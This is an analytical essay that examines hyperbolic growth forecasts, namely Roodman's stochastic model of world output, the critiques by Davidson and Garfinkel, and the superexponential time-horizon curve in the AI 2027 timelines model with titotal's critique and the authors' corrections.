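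The forecaster had kept q at 3 or below because similar exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and because an infinite horizon seemed likely to follow a one-month horizon within a few months. Without that restriction, the error kept falling until q reached 40, which makes B only 0.025 and the hyperbola almost an exponential. At the growth rate of the exponential fitted to the same data, the hyperbola's singularity would be about 22 years away.

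The date at which a fitted hyperbola reaches infinity is sensitive to measurement error. METR originally gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The simplest hyperbola through o3 in April 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November reaches infinity four and a half months after Opus 4.5's release if we use the central estimate, and three weeks after if we use the top of the interval. At the bottom of the interval, the horizon has not grown since o3, so there is no singularity.

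None of this rules out a gently accelerating hyperbola. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* compared one with an exponential on METR's measure and found almost as much support for the hyperbola. The evidence against a steep hyperbola is much stronger, because its predicted dates have passed.

### What a singularity can mean

Population and output cannot become infinite, so a hyperbola fitted to either must fail before its singularity date, and it may fail much sooner. For example, world population growth began to slow 64 years before the singularity date in the 1960 formula.

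We can estimate when a hyperbola must fail by comparing its growth with the speed of the process behind it. For a simple hyperbola, the time the quantity would take to grow by a factor of e at its current relative growth rate equals the time left until the singularity. Yakovenko argues that population had to leave the curve once this time was comparable to a human lifetime. Staying on the curve would eventually have required people to raise new generations in a few months, which is impossible.

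AI development also takes time. One month before its singularity, a hyperbola with q = 3 doubles in about six days, so developers would have to release better models every few days for the measured horizon to keep up.

The date T is still useful for estimating when a quantity will reach finite milestones. On a simple hyperbola, the quantity reaches ten times its present level after 90% of the wait until T, and 100 times after 99%. If the rule holds for long enough, T closely approximates the date of any very large milestone. With a larger q, milestones are more spread out. In the fit to METR's data with q = 5, the one-month horizon comes a year before the singularity.

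A time horizon, unlike a population, can be infinite, because an AI might succeed more often than not on tasks of any length. The forecaster who fitted the hyperbola took an infinite time horizon to mean that AI could do any cognitive task a professional software engineer can do, which would not necessarily include making research breakthroughs or improving itself. Such an AI would still have finite abilities and make mistakes.

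METR could not observe an infinite horizon directly because its tasks have finite lengths. An AI that passed all of them might have a month-long, century-long or infinite horizon.

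## A random hyperbolic model of world output

A fitted hyperbola gives one date for infinite output and no estimate of how far off that date might be. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020), the technical paper behind *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, adds random shocks to hyperbolic growth, so its model produces a range of possible histories instead of a single curve. The paper fits this model to gross world product (GWP) since 10,000 BCE. In the fitted model, output almost certainly reaches infinity this century, and the median year is 2047.

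### Why a fixed hyperbola is a poor statistical model

The simplest way to fit a hyperbola to history is least squares, which treats the gaps between the curve and the data as errors. But any curve fits if the errors can take any form. Roodman made this point in a comment on Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), using the Manhattan skyline as an example of a curve that would fit. Testing a fit therefore requires an assumption about how the errors behave, usually that they are independent. That assumption fails for world output because a plague or a collapsing empire can hold output below the curve for generations, so one low value tends to follow another.

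In his 1993 study of population, Kremer partly avoided this problem by predicting growth in each interval from the level at its start, so that a shock becomes part of the next starting point. However, the method is inconsistent across intervals of different lengths. Suppose the growth rule holds over five years, with a random error. Unexpectedly high growth in the first five years raises the level, which raises expected growth in the next five. Ten-year growth should therefore have a long upper tail, but Kremer's method gives it the same simple kind of error as five-year growth. This inconsistency is worse for the GWP series, which is very unevenly spaced.

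To compare the precision of Kremer's method with that of his own, Roodman simulated histories with a known exponent B, the power that links growth to the level of output, and estimated B with both methods. The estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136 with Kremer's method and 0.050 with Roodman's. The simulated histories came from Roodman's own model, so his method was bound to be more precise, but the size of the difference is informative.

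### Adding shocks at every moment

Roodman starts from the hyperbolic equation and adds a term for steady loss, then a term for chance:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Y is output, dt is a very short time step, and dY is the change in output during that step. The term with s represents reinvestment, which produces hyperbolic growth when B is above zero. A negative δ represents depreciation, such as buildings that decay and skills that people forget. The last term is random: dW is a draw with a mean of zero and a variance of dt, and σ sets the size of the shocks.

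A process like this, which moves at every moment by a predictable drift plus a random nudge, is called a diffusion. Each run of the equation gives a different history. Roodman imagines one in which someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, output rises, and all later growth is faster. The future depends only on the current level of output, not on how fast output has been growing.

The shocks get larger as the economy grows. With Roodman's estimated values, an economy with the world's output in 10,000 BCE has an expected growth rate of 0.016% a year, and a typical shock changes one year's growth by half a percentage point. At 2019 output, expected growth is 7% and a typical shock is 10 percentage points. Actual annual growth in Roodman's series has stayed between −0.7% and 7.3% since 1950, so the model's modern economy is much more erratic than the real one. Roodman chose this form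 for the random term because it makes the equation solvable, and warns that it is inflexible and may lead the model to misestimate how random history has been.

### The change of variable

The equation becomes manageable after the substitution X = Y^(−B). As output rises, X falls, and output is infinite exactly when X reaches zero. Without shocks or depreciation, X falls in a straight line. With them, it follows

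dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −B·δ and c = −B·s + σ²B(B + 1)/2. The second part of c appears because the substitution is curved, so that equal shocks up and down in Y do not cancel out in X.

The mathematician William Feller solved this equation in 1951, and economists later used a version of it to model interest rates. His solution gives the exact probability distribution of X, and therefore of output, at any later date. It requires no simulation and applies as easily to a gap of 5,000 years as to a gap of nine.

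The solution also needs a rule for what happens when X reaches zero. X can either bounce back or stay at zero, in which case output stays infinite. Roodman tried both rules, and the second fitted the data better.

### Estimating the exponent

Roodman estimated the model by maximum likelihood. For any choice of parameters, Feller's solution gives the probability density of each GWP value, given the previous value and the number of years between them. Multiplying these densities gives the likelihood of the whole series, and a computer searches for the parameters that maximize it. The oldest figures count about a third as much as modern ones because they are so uncertain.

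The preferred data set has 35 values. It includes only one value per decade after 1950, plus 2019, because annual figures contain recessions and recoveries that could bias B downward. The estimate of B is 0.552, with a standard error of 0.049. The growth rate therefore doubles each time output rises 3.5-fold.

A model with constant exponential growth fits significantly worse than the hyperbolic model (p < 0.001). This rules out a single growth rate over 12,000 years, which few people would defend, but not Hanson's separate exponential eras.

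The choice of data affects both the exponent and the date:

| Data used | B | Median year of infinite output |
|---|---|---|
| From 10,000 BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.55 | 2047 |
| From 10,000 BCE, annual values after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 |
| From 1 million BCE, one value per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 |
| From 1 million BCE, annual values after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 |

Roodman mildly prefers the first version because it starts well after the emergence of language, which probably changed how ideas spread and therefore how growth worked. When the same model is fitted to population instead of output, the exponent is almost the same, at 0.56, but the median date is 2175 because population growth has slowed so much.

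### The spread around 2047

The solution also gives a simple approximation for the wait until output becomes infinite:

wait = X₀ / (a·G)

X₀ is today's value of X, and G is drawn from a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided bell curves, with a shape parameter of 1 − c/a, or 23.8. At 2019 output, X₀/a is about 651. The median of G is about 23.4, so the median wait is 651/23.4, or about 28 years. Ninety percent of the draws of G fall between 16.4 and 32.3, which puts the explosion between 2039 and 2059.

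That range covers only randomness in the future path of output. Uncertainty in the parameters also gives the median date a standard error of 8 years, or a 95% range from 2031 to 2063. Neither range accounts for the possibility that the equation is wrong.

The fitted model puts the chance that output never explodes at about 1 in 10^69. To avoid exploding, output would have to fall so far that depreciation exceeded reinvestment, which under these estimates happens below about $69 million a year, roughly a millionth of output in 2019. But such a tiny probability is a poor guide to the real world, because even a 1% chance that the model is wrong matters far more.

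Randomness makes the timing uncertain, roughly in proportion to the length of the wait. Starting from 10,000 BCE, the median explosion comes in 1527, and the middle 90% of histories explode between about 1900 BCE and 7400 CE. Shocks also delay the date slightly. With the same s and B but no shocks, output would become infinite around 2044.

Roodman had hoped that adding chance to the model would make infinite output possible but not inevitable, but the explosion remains. Random shocks can speed up or slow down the feedback from output to growth, but they do not remove it.

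### How well the model fits

Roodman simulated 10,000 histories of world output starting in 10,000 BCE. Actual output mostly stayed between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. This match is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Roodman had chosen the parameters to fit the same data. The 35 values of actual output also belong to a single history, so a path near the middle at one date will probably be near the middle at the next.

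A stricter test is to predict each value from the one before it and record the percentile at which the actual value falls. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100, with no pattern over time. Their spread is consistent with an even one (p = 0.49), though perhaps only because there are so few of them. But they do show a pattern over time (p = 0.007). They are high in the 19th century and fall steadily after 1960.

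The pattern is clearer when the model uses only data from before each date. Roodman found that output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of histories simulated from 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile, while all four values since 1990 were at low percentiles. In this model, therefore, both the industrial revolution and the steadiness of growth since then were more than ordinary fluctuations.

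### Natural resources and collapse

Roodman's paper also contains a model with several inputs, which has no random term. Output depends on technology A, capital K, population P, human capital H (skills and education) and natural resources R:

Y = A·K^0.3·P^0.3·H^0.3·R^0.1

The exponents on all inputs except technology add up to one, so doubling those inputs doubles output. Doubling technology as well quadruples output. Larger output then pays for more of every input, including technology, so growth accelerates.

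Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates, regardless of output. Roodman lets every input depend on output, so steady growth almost never occurs. The economy either decays or explodes, and a tiny difference can determine which. In one pair of simulations, the starting stocks of technology, capital and human capital differed by 0.3%. The economy with the larger stocks exploded around year 1800 of the simulation, and the other never did.

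Those simulations hold natural resources constant. In another simulation, resources regrow by 0.1% a year and production consumes them. They accumulate at first, so the takeoff comes about a thousand years earlier. As the economy booms, it depletes them much faster than they regrow, and output falls to almost nothing.

This simulation is an illustration, not a forecast. Roodman chose the depletion rate instead of estimating it, and the people in the model never respond to scarcity by conserving resources or finding substitutes. But the simulation does show that a model can match the long acceleration and still end in collapse, which answers the common objection that models of accelerating growth must be wrong because they predict infinite output.

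### The growth slowdown

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, assessed whether GWP could grow by more than 30% a year at some point before 2100. The world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900, doubling every 20 to 30 years (Davidson 2021, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*). At 30%, it would double every 2 to 3 years.

Davidson began by studying Roodman's model and came to trust its dates less, partly because it overpredicts growth over the last 60 years. The table compares actual growth with the median growth that Roodman's final estimates imply, with each period starting from the actual level of output.

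| Period | Model's median growth per year | Actual growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–1970 | 2.1% | 5.0% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% |
| 1990–2000 | 4.3% | 3.1% |
| 2000–2010 | 5.2% | 3.9% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.6% | 3.6% |

In this version the model overpredicts growth only from the 1980s on, because it was fitted to data that include the later slowdown. When Roodman used only data from before each date, actual growth fell short of the predictions from 1960 on. The trend is wrong in both cases, as the model's growth rate triples over the six periods while actual growth declines.

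The predicted explosion has also moved later. The median date was 2031 with data up to 2000, and 2047 with data up to 2019. Using DeLong's output estimates up to 2000 instead gave a median of 2022, which has already passed.

The model's median growth rate for 2020 was 7%, about twice the recent rate. Davidson says this is because the model bases growth on the level of output, not on recent growth. Output is now far above its 20th-century average, so the model predicts faster growth than in that century. Two economies of the same size would get the same forecast even if one had been growing at 2% and the other at 10%.

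The high starting growth rate makes the predicted date much earlier. Without shocks and with B at 0.552, a hyperbola reaches infinity in 26 years if growth starts at 7%, 52 years at 3.5% and 91 years at 2%, which is closer to the recent rate in the richest economies. Davidson made a similar adjustment to the full model. The year its median growth rate reached 30% moved from 2043 to about 2075 with a starting rate of 3.5%, and to 2110 or later with 2%.

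Davidson does not claim that the adjusted versions are better, because they will be too pessimistic if the recent slowdown is temporary. Roodman similarly says that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation and that this one could be a century-long pause. But the model contains nothing that would cause or end such a pause, so it cannot show whether the slowdown is temporary.

### Whether the old feedback still works

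Davidson's other objection is that Roodman's one-variable model depends in practice on Kremer's link from higher output to more people, even though it has no separate term for population. Since about 1880, falling fertility in richer countries has broken that link. Davidson argues that without it, explosive growth requires fairly extreme assumptions about technology.

Davidson prefers models in which each improvement in technology takes more research than the last. Steady progress then requires an exponentially growing number of researchers, which is roughly what the world has had. These models can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth since 1900. If population levels off, they predict that growth will gradually slow.

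Roodman's paper offers a partial reply. In the United States, output per person has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, even though population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. If population growth were the main cause of steady growth, output per person should have grown more slowly over time. But the number of researchers can grow faster than the population for a long time as a larger share of people go into research, so the American record does not refute Davidson's explanation.

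AI could restore the missing link if output can be spent on AI systems that do the work of people. Davidson's report, published by Open Philanthropy, concludes that sufficiently advanced AI could plausibly drive explosive growth for this reason, but acknowledges that output per person in the leading economies has so far shown no sign of accelerating. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) builds on Davidson's analysis and also argues that AI could bring back the increasing returns behind past acceleration.

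Roodman's model describes what happens while the feedback operates, so it cannot predict when AI will restart the feedback. Davidson therefore takes the model as evidence that growth could accelerate dramatically, but gives little weight to the date it predicts when forecasting AI.

### The ancient data

Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* examines the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the world economy from the beginning of farming until the 20th century. Garfinkel found very little support for it. Growth clearly accelerated around the industrial revolution, but a one-time change fits the evidence at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

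As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Roodman took his figures for that period from the same atlas Kremer used, so the criticism applies to both.

Roodman tested how errors in the ancient data affect the forecast. Dividing the earliest output figure by 2.7, and later ones by steadily less, lowered B to 0.49 and moved the median date to 2050. Multiplying by the same factors gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043. The forecast therefore changes little if the ancient figures are consistently too high or too low. But because this test moves neighbouring values together, it is a weak test of an error in just one of them.

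In a reply to Garfinkel, the AI researcher Paul Christiano showed how much can depend on a single figure. If the world economy grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, the same rate would have produced about 13,000-fold growth over the previous 10,000 years. In Roodman's series it grew only 49-fold, which implies a large acceleration long before industry. But if the figure for the year 1 is too low, and the economy only doubled from then to 1500, the same calculation gives 100-fold growth, which is close enough to 49 that there may have been no acceleration at all. Christiano accepted that the data could easily be this wrong.

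Garfinkel also estimated the exponent directly from population data up to 1700 and got an interval of about −0.2 to 0.5. This interval includes zero, which corresponds to exponential growth, and Roodman's estimate of 0.55 is just outside it. So the evidence for a positive exponent depends heavily on the last three centuries.

Christiano still considered continuous acceleration the better default, because Hanson's three exponentials, despite their extra parameters, fit badly after 1500, when the data are best. Garfinkel replied that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. The period also began with an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize from the Americas, which probably caused much of the rise in population elsewhere.

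Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested an exponent of exactly 1, although any exponent above zero leads to infinite output. He is right, but his objection does not answer the argument for a one-time change. Roodman was also open to a one-time change, and gave significant weight to the idea that the accelerations are all in the past. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* calls the past data a reasonable but ambiguous fit with accelerating growth.

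Growth today is hundreds of times faster than in ancient times, so the overall acceleration holds despite the dispute. It is still uncertain whether growth rose smoothly with output. The date of 2047 depends on that, because the model requires the same rule to connect growth and output at every level.

### Instability, and growth since 2019

Roodman does not expect infinite output. His equation leaves out factors that hardly matter at ordinary growth rates but would matter enormously near the singularity, such as the time new ideas take to spread, the energy needed for production, and changes in people's behaviour as conditions change. These limits could stop growth but still allow output to become very large first. If output does become that large, Roodman considers AI the most plausible cause.

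Roodman concludes more broadly that the world economy is unstable. When growth depends on the size of the economy, small disturbances can build on themselves, so output might soar, collapse, or do both in turn. Economists usually study economies that settle into steady growth, and Roodman thinks this makes the future look more predictable than it is. So even someone who gives the random model only a little weight should take extreme outcomes in both directions more seriously.

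So far, growth has stayed ordinary. According to the International Monetary Fund, world output fell by about 3% in 2020, rose by more than 6% in 2021, and then grew by between 3% and 4% a year through 2025, which left it roughly 19% above its 2019 level. The median path in Roodman's model is about 55% above that level in 2025. But the model's shocks are so large that about one path in six grows at least this slowly. Restarting the model from 2025 output with the same parameters moves the median explosion date from 2047 to about 2050.

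## The superexponential curve in the AI 2027 timelines model

*AI 2027* is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published in April 2025. In it, a leading company builds a superhuman coder in March 2027, and AI surpasses people at virtually every cognitive task within about a year. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) argues that a superhuman coder could arrive that soon. One of its two methods extends METR's time-horizon series. In 40–45% of that method's simulations, the horizon follows a superexponential curve that reaches infinity within a few years.

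### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

To count as a superhuman coder in the forecast, an AI agent must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as an AI company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many of these agents as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing power.

The method has four steps:

1. Start from the best measured horizon. This was 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The whole model uses 80% horizons instead of the usual 50% ones.
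2. Choose the horizon that a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's central estimate was 10 years of work and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.
3. Draw a path from the first horizon to the second. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a compromise between METR's long-run rate of about 7 months and the faster rates since 2023.
4. Add about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtract about one because companies have better models than they release, and shorten the wait to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

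Lifland thought a six-month horizon would be enough if the tasks were real work and the human times came from the best engineers. He raised the requirement to 10 years because METR's tasks are tidier than real projects and its participants worked on unfamiliar code, which slowed them down. His 80% range was one month to 1,200 years.

The simulation draws most of these numbers at random from such ranges. It also picks one of three paths, with the probabilities below. The last two columns show how long each path takes with the central values, before the adjustments in step 4. A work-year is 2,000 hours and a work-month is 160.

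| Path | Each doubling takes | Lifland's probability | Jurkovic's probability | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to a 1.5-month horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | the same time | 45% | 50% | 73 | 45 |
| Superexponential | 10% less time | 45% | 40% | 37 | 29 |
| Subexponential | 10% more time | 10% | 10% | 168 | 71 |

These are months of progress at the 2024 pace. If AI speeds up research, each calendar month contains more than a month of such progress, so even the "exponential" path becomes superexponential in calendar time. The April text, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, didn't explain this next to the probabilities. Lifland and Jurkovic added a note there in December 2025, after a critic called the label misleading.

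### What a 10% shortening implies

If each doubling takes a fixed fraction q of the time the previous one took, and q is less than 1, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. That time is D / (1 − q), where D is the length of the first doubling. With q = 0.9, as in the earlier example, and a first doubling of 4.5 months, the total is 45 months. A simulation that starts in April 2025 therefore reaches an infinite horizon in January 2029.

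The forecast described this rule in words, without an equation. The critic who wrote the equation out was titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, a pseudonymous computational physicist whose post appeared in June 2025. With h₀ for the starting horizon, the smooth curve through the doublings is

h = h₀ / (1 − (1 − q)·t/D)^s, where s = ln 2 / ln(1/q)

For the model's central values, with t in months, this becomes

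h = 15 minutes / (1 − t/45)^6.58

The superexponential curve is a hyperbola. Each doubling of the horizon takes 10% less time than the one before, which multiplies the growth rate by 1/0.9, or about 1.11. The growth rate is therefore proportional to the horizon to the power 0.15, and the increase per month to the horizon to the power 1.15. The feedback is much weaker than in Roodman's model of world output, where the exponent corresponding to 0.15 is 0.55, but the singularity is close because the first doubling takes only 4.5 months.

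The starting horizon doesn't appear in D / (1 − q), so changing it can't move the singularity. The table shows Lifland's 10-year milestone with a starting horizon a thousand times shorter, and with one of 15 nanoseconds.

| Starting horizon | Doublings to 10 years | Months, exponential | Months, superexponential | Months to an infinite horizon, superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 | 37 | 45 |
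| 0.9 seconds | 26.3 | 118 | 42 | 45 |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 | 44.8 | 45 |

Cutting the starting horizon a thousandfold delays the milestone by almost four years on the exponential path and by five months on the superexponential one.

The required horizon has just as little effect on the superexponential forecast. Going from the bottom to the top of Lifland's range, from one month to 1,200 years, delays the forecast date by more than five years on the exponential path but only 13 months on the superexponential one. Forecasters who accept the superexponential curve will therefore get similar dates even if they disagree widely about the horizon a superhuman coder needs.

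The date depends instead on D and q. If each doubling takes 5% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite after 90 months. With a 15% reduction it takes 30 months, and with 20% it takes less than two years. Yet the April model used 10% (a factor of 0.9) in every superexponential simulation, with no range around it. Lifland later called this choice crude in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, and said he had picked 0.9 because it seemed roughly reasonable.

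### The nanosecond objection

Titotal took the insensitivity to the starting point as a sign that the curve was wrong. Under this curve, an AI that could manage only nanosecond tasks would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029, even if the job required a horizon of a trillion years. A Reddit user, mambo-12345, had tried a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation, and the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035.

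The authors answered that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the doubling time. They think doublings get easier because the AI is more capable, so the doubling time depends on the horizon. An AI with a much shorter horizon should be further back on the same curve, where doublings take longer.

This moves the singularity from 45 months away to 129. A curve with a doubling time of 4.5 months at a time horizon of 15 minutes has a doubling time of about 13 months at 0.9 seconds. The curve takes those extra seven years to climb from 0.9 seconds to 15 minutes.

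The reply is algebraically correct, so the nanosecond test doesn't refute the curve. But it also means that the 4.5 months and the 10% have to be right specifically for an AI with a 15-minute horizon. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the blogger thezvi, who defended much of the forecast, agreed that the model breaks if it starts from tiny horizons. He suggested that the superexponential effect should begin only once horizons are at least minutes long.

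Lifland had already made a change of this kind in May 2025. In the revised model, growth is superexponential from the start in only 25% of simulations. In most of the others, superexponential growth begins at a longer horizon, so about 90% of simulations eventually become superexponential. titotal saw no justification for a delayed start, since the recent speedup in METR's data couldn't be evidence for superexponential growth that hadn't started yet. Lifland chose a delayed start because he found the argument for easier doublings much more convincing at long horizons. He thought going from 100 years to 1,000 was likely to be far easier than going from one day to ten, but he was less sure that going from one week to ten would be.

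### The reasons given for the shape

The forecast gave two main reasons to expect superexponential growth, and two more in footnotes. The first was that METR's doubling time had fallen from about 7 months over 2019–2025 to 3.5 months since 2024. titotal objected that a faster exponential, or a temporary burst, would explain this equally well. The forecasters conceded that the recent data were not strong evidence and said they relied on the conceptual arguments.

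Another critic thought the forecast counted the speedup twice. The model already lets AI accelerate research, which could explain the recent data even if the underlying curve is only exponential. Lifland replied that AI-accelerated research and superexponential growth are separate effects. They are separate in the model, but a faster trend in calendar time doesn't show which of them caused it.

The second reason was that long tasks differ from one another less than short ones do. Lifland and Jurkovic wrote that, for people, the step from one-month to two-month tasks seems smaller than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. Under the 10% rule, the step from one month to two should take 63% as much progress as the step from one day to two.

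titotal doubted this even for people, and doubted it more for AI. An amateur can often get through a week's job by following tutorials and copying code, but a year-long project needs someone with years of experience. Language models learn from examples, and the world has far more examples of short tasks than of long ones. The forecast contained a similar doubt in a footnote, which said that growth could be subexponential if each longer horizon required a lot of training on tasks of that length.

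On the other side, thezvi argued that anyone who can sustain an effort reliably for a year has solved most of what makes a ten-year effort hard. For people, the remaining difficulty is mainly that they age and their priorities change, and an AI has neither problem. Compounding errors could still stop an AI that can't recover from them.

In December 2025 Lifland extended the argument by dividing the skills a task needs into specialized knowledge and what he called long-horizon agency, which includes planning, breaking a problem into parts, and noticing mistakes. An AI moving from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly needs more knowledge, which it has to acquire subject by subject. Better agency matters most in moving from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks. The same few agency skills apply at every stage of every long project, so a small improvement in them should extend the horizon a great deal.

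Some evidence for this has since come from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which argues that horizons on software tasks with easily checked results are already growing superexponentially, because the AI can keep testing its work and fixing its mistakes. The post finds AI more limited on many other kinds of tasks, where it has poor judgment and trouble recognizing its errors. A superhuman coder would have to do both kinds of tasks.

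To check the 10% figure, Lifland, who chose the curve, estimated how hard various doublings would be before looking at what his answers implied for it. The curve didn't match his estimates well. He expected growth to become substantially superexponential only at horizons of weeks to months, whereas the formula shortens every doubling by the same fraction from 15 minutes onwards. He judged the curve too aggressive at short horizons relative to long ones, but found no better formula of similar simplicity. The early part of the curve is also the only part that anyone can compare with data.

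One of the footnoted reasons was a mistake. Companies had been releasing models sooner after training them, and the forecasters took this as a sign that growth was more superexponential than it looked. titotal pointed out that the shorter delay suggests slower growth. Suppose one model came out seven months after its training ended, and another, released two years later, came out after only one month. Their training ended 30 months apart, so progress between them was slower than the release dates suggest. The forecasters withdrew the argument.

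The remaining reason to expect superexponential growth was that a sufficiently capable AI should have an infinite horizon. In April 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic weren't sure that this was true under METR's definition, or that it was very informative about the horizons they were forecasting. titotal rejected the argument. By 2026 it was Lifland's main reason, and he told AXRP that he put about 90% on superexponential growth.

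Near the end of the curve, with the central values, the horizon grows from 1,000 work-years to 10,000 in about five weeks. A company's computing power, data and staff hardly change in that time, and the model counts the help from AI researchers separately. In a later comment, titotal asked what would cause such a jump. The skills argument could explain it only if AI can improve those skills that quickly without a new round of training.

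### Fit to past data

The AI 2027 timelines forecast was published without being tested against past data. titotal tested it by running the simulation backwards from 2025 with Jurkovic's central values. The superexponential curve fit METR's earlier measurements badly, and the exponential curve fit them better but still not well.

The cause was mostly the allowance for AI speeding up research. The model represents this with a multiplier, which is 1 if AI gives no help. Lifland's central values were 1.1 in 2025 and 8.5 at the arrival of a superhuman coder. With x for the fraction of the way between the two, the April code calculated the multiplier as

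1.1 · (8.5 / 1.1)^x

Before 2025, x is negative, and the multiplier soon falls below 1 as we go back in time. With Jurkovic's values, it is around 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools made research slower than it would have been without AI. But Jurkovic estimated that the tools of 2022–2024 had made progress on algorithms 3–30% faster.

The authors accepted this point and traced it to a bug. Lifland had meant to interpolate the gain over 1, which gives

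1 + 0.1 · (7.5 / 0.1)^x

This version never falls below 1. Halfway to a superhuman coder, it gives a multiplier of 1.87, where the April code gave 3.06.

Fixing the bug reversed which path fitted the old measurements better. The superexponential path now fitted them much better, and the exponential path did worse on the earliest ones. A rough calculation that assumes no help from AI shows why. For mid-2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, the superexponential curve gives a horizon of about 4 seconds and the exponential curve gives about a tenth of a second, while METR's estimate is about 2 seconds.

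This is weak support for the curve. The exponential path misses the early models because its 4.5-month doubling time was deliberately set shorter than the long-run one. An exponential with METR's 7-month doubling time wouldn't have this problem. The authors also said that the good fit was largely luck, because they chose the 10% figure without checking it against past data. They give little weight to models before GPT-3.5, because METR measured those on a different kind of task.

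Even a good fit to past data would have left the forecast uncertain. titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to METR's data. One was the AI 2027 curve, with a first doubling of 4.6 months and each later doubling 8.4% shorter than the one before. The other, "quadexp", made the logarithm of the time horizon a quadratic function of time. The curves were almost indistinguishable up to 2025, but by 2030 the first had reached an infinite time horizon, while the second was at a few months.

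The critique ends with six curves, each with an argument for giving some of the data more weight. The curve in which each doubling takes 20% less time than the last reaches both forecasters' required horizons in mid-2026. METR's long-run exponential reaches Jurkovic's in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035, and a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10 hours never reaches either. The forecasters said they agreed with this part of the critique and liked it. They still found their curve more plausible than quadexp if growth is superexponential, though they based this on intuition.

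### The published graph

Many readers first saw the curve in a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed METR's measurements and a line rising steeply through 2027. According to the caption, each doubling gets 15% easier, although the model used 10%. If the first doubling took 4.5 months and each later one were 15% shorter than the one before, the horizon would become infinite in October 2027, 15 months earlier than in the model.

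titotal found that the line didn't come from the model at all. It didn't match the caption either. The horizon took about a year and a half to go from 8 seconds to 16, and only about a year for the next doubling, a drop of a third. The first version also left out GPT-2 and GPT-3 and plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15.

Lifland confirmed that the line was a simplified illustration. He had raised the shortening to 15% as a rough substitute for AI speeding up research, and had chosen the line so that it reached a superhuman coder at about the date in the scenario. He had meant to replace it with a real simulation but ran out of time before publication. Months later, the authors found a bug in the code for the line. It made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon.

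Scott Alexander and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had meanwhile shared the graph with new models added. Alexander wrote that the results seemed to support one of the group's predictions. Kokotajlo called them consistent with the superexponential but said it was much too early to tell. Lifland compared the line with simulations that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027. The line was at the edge of their range and higher than most of them in 2025.

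The authors apologized for the graph but argued that it had understated their case. A typical simulation had lower horizons in 2025 than the graph showed, so the new models would have been above its path instead of on it. This is correct, but models above the path would mainly have been evidence that horizons were doubling quickly. As the authors acknowledged, they would have provided little evidence about whether doubling times were shrinking.

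### How much of the date came from the curve

thezvi notes that the model has two separate sources of superexponential growth, the shrinking doubling times and the help that AI gives to research. The table shows what each contributes to the arrival of a superhuman coder. It uses Lifland's central values and includes the small adjustments for cost, speed and unreleased models. It leaves out a slowdown that the code applies from 2029, which would make the latest dates later still.

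| Path | No help from AI | April 2025 code | Bug fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | August 2031 | July 2028 | May 2029 |
| Superexponential | July 2028 | December 2026 | May 2027 |

In the April model, each source alone brings the date forward by about three years. Together they bring it forward by four years and eight months, less than the sum, because when one shortens the wait, the other has less time left to cut. Lifland's published median of August 2027 falls between the two dates in the middle column, as we would expect from a model that gives the two paths equal weight.

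A forecaster who accepted everything except the superexponential curve would still have expected a superhuman coder in 2028. Without either source, the expected date would have been in the 2030s.

Later corrections moved Lifland's median to November 2029, a delay of 27 months. The first 18 came from the May 2025 revision, which followed suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson. Lifland and Jurkovic list the effect of each change, measured with 5,000 simulations:

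| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research | 13 months later |
| Superexponential growth more likely at longer horizons | 5 months later |
| Uncertainty about how much of AI progress comes from software | 3 months later |
| Uncertainty about the 10% shortening | 1 month later |
| Larger share of progress from software | 1 month earlier |

The effects don't add up to exactly 18 months, because they interact and the simulations are random. Fixing the bug in the research multiplier added the other nine months. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

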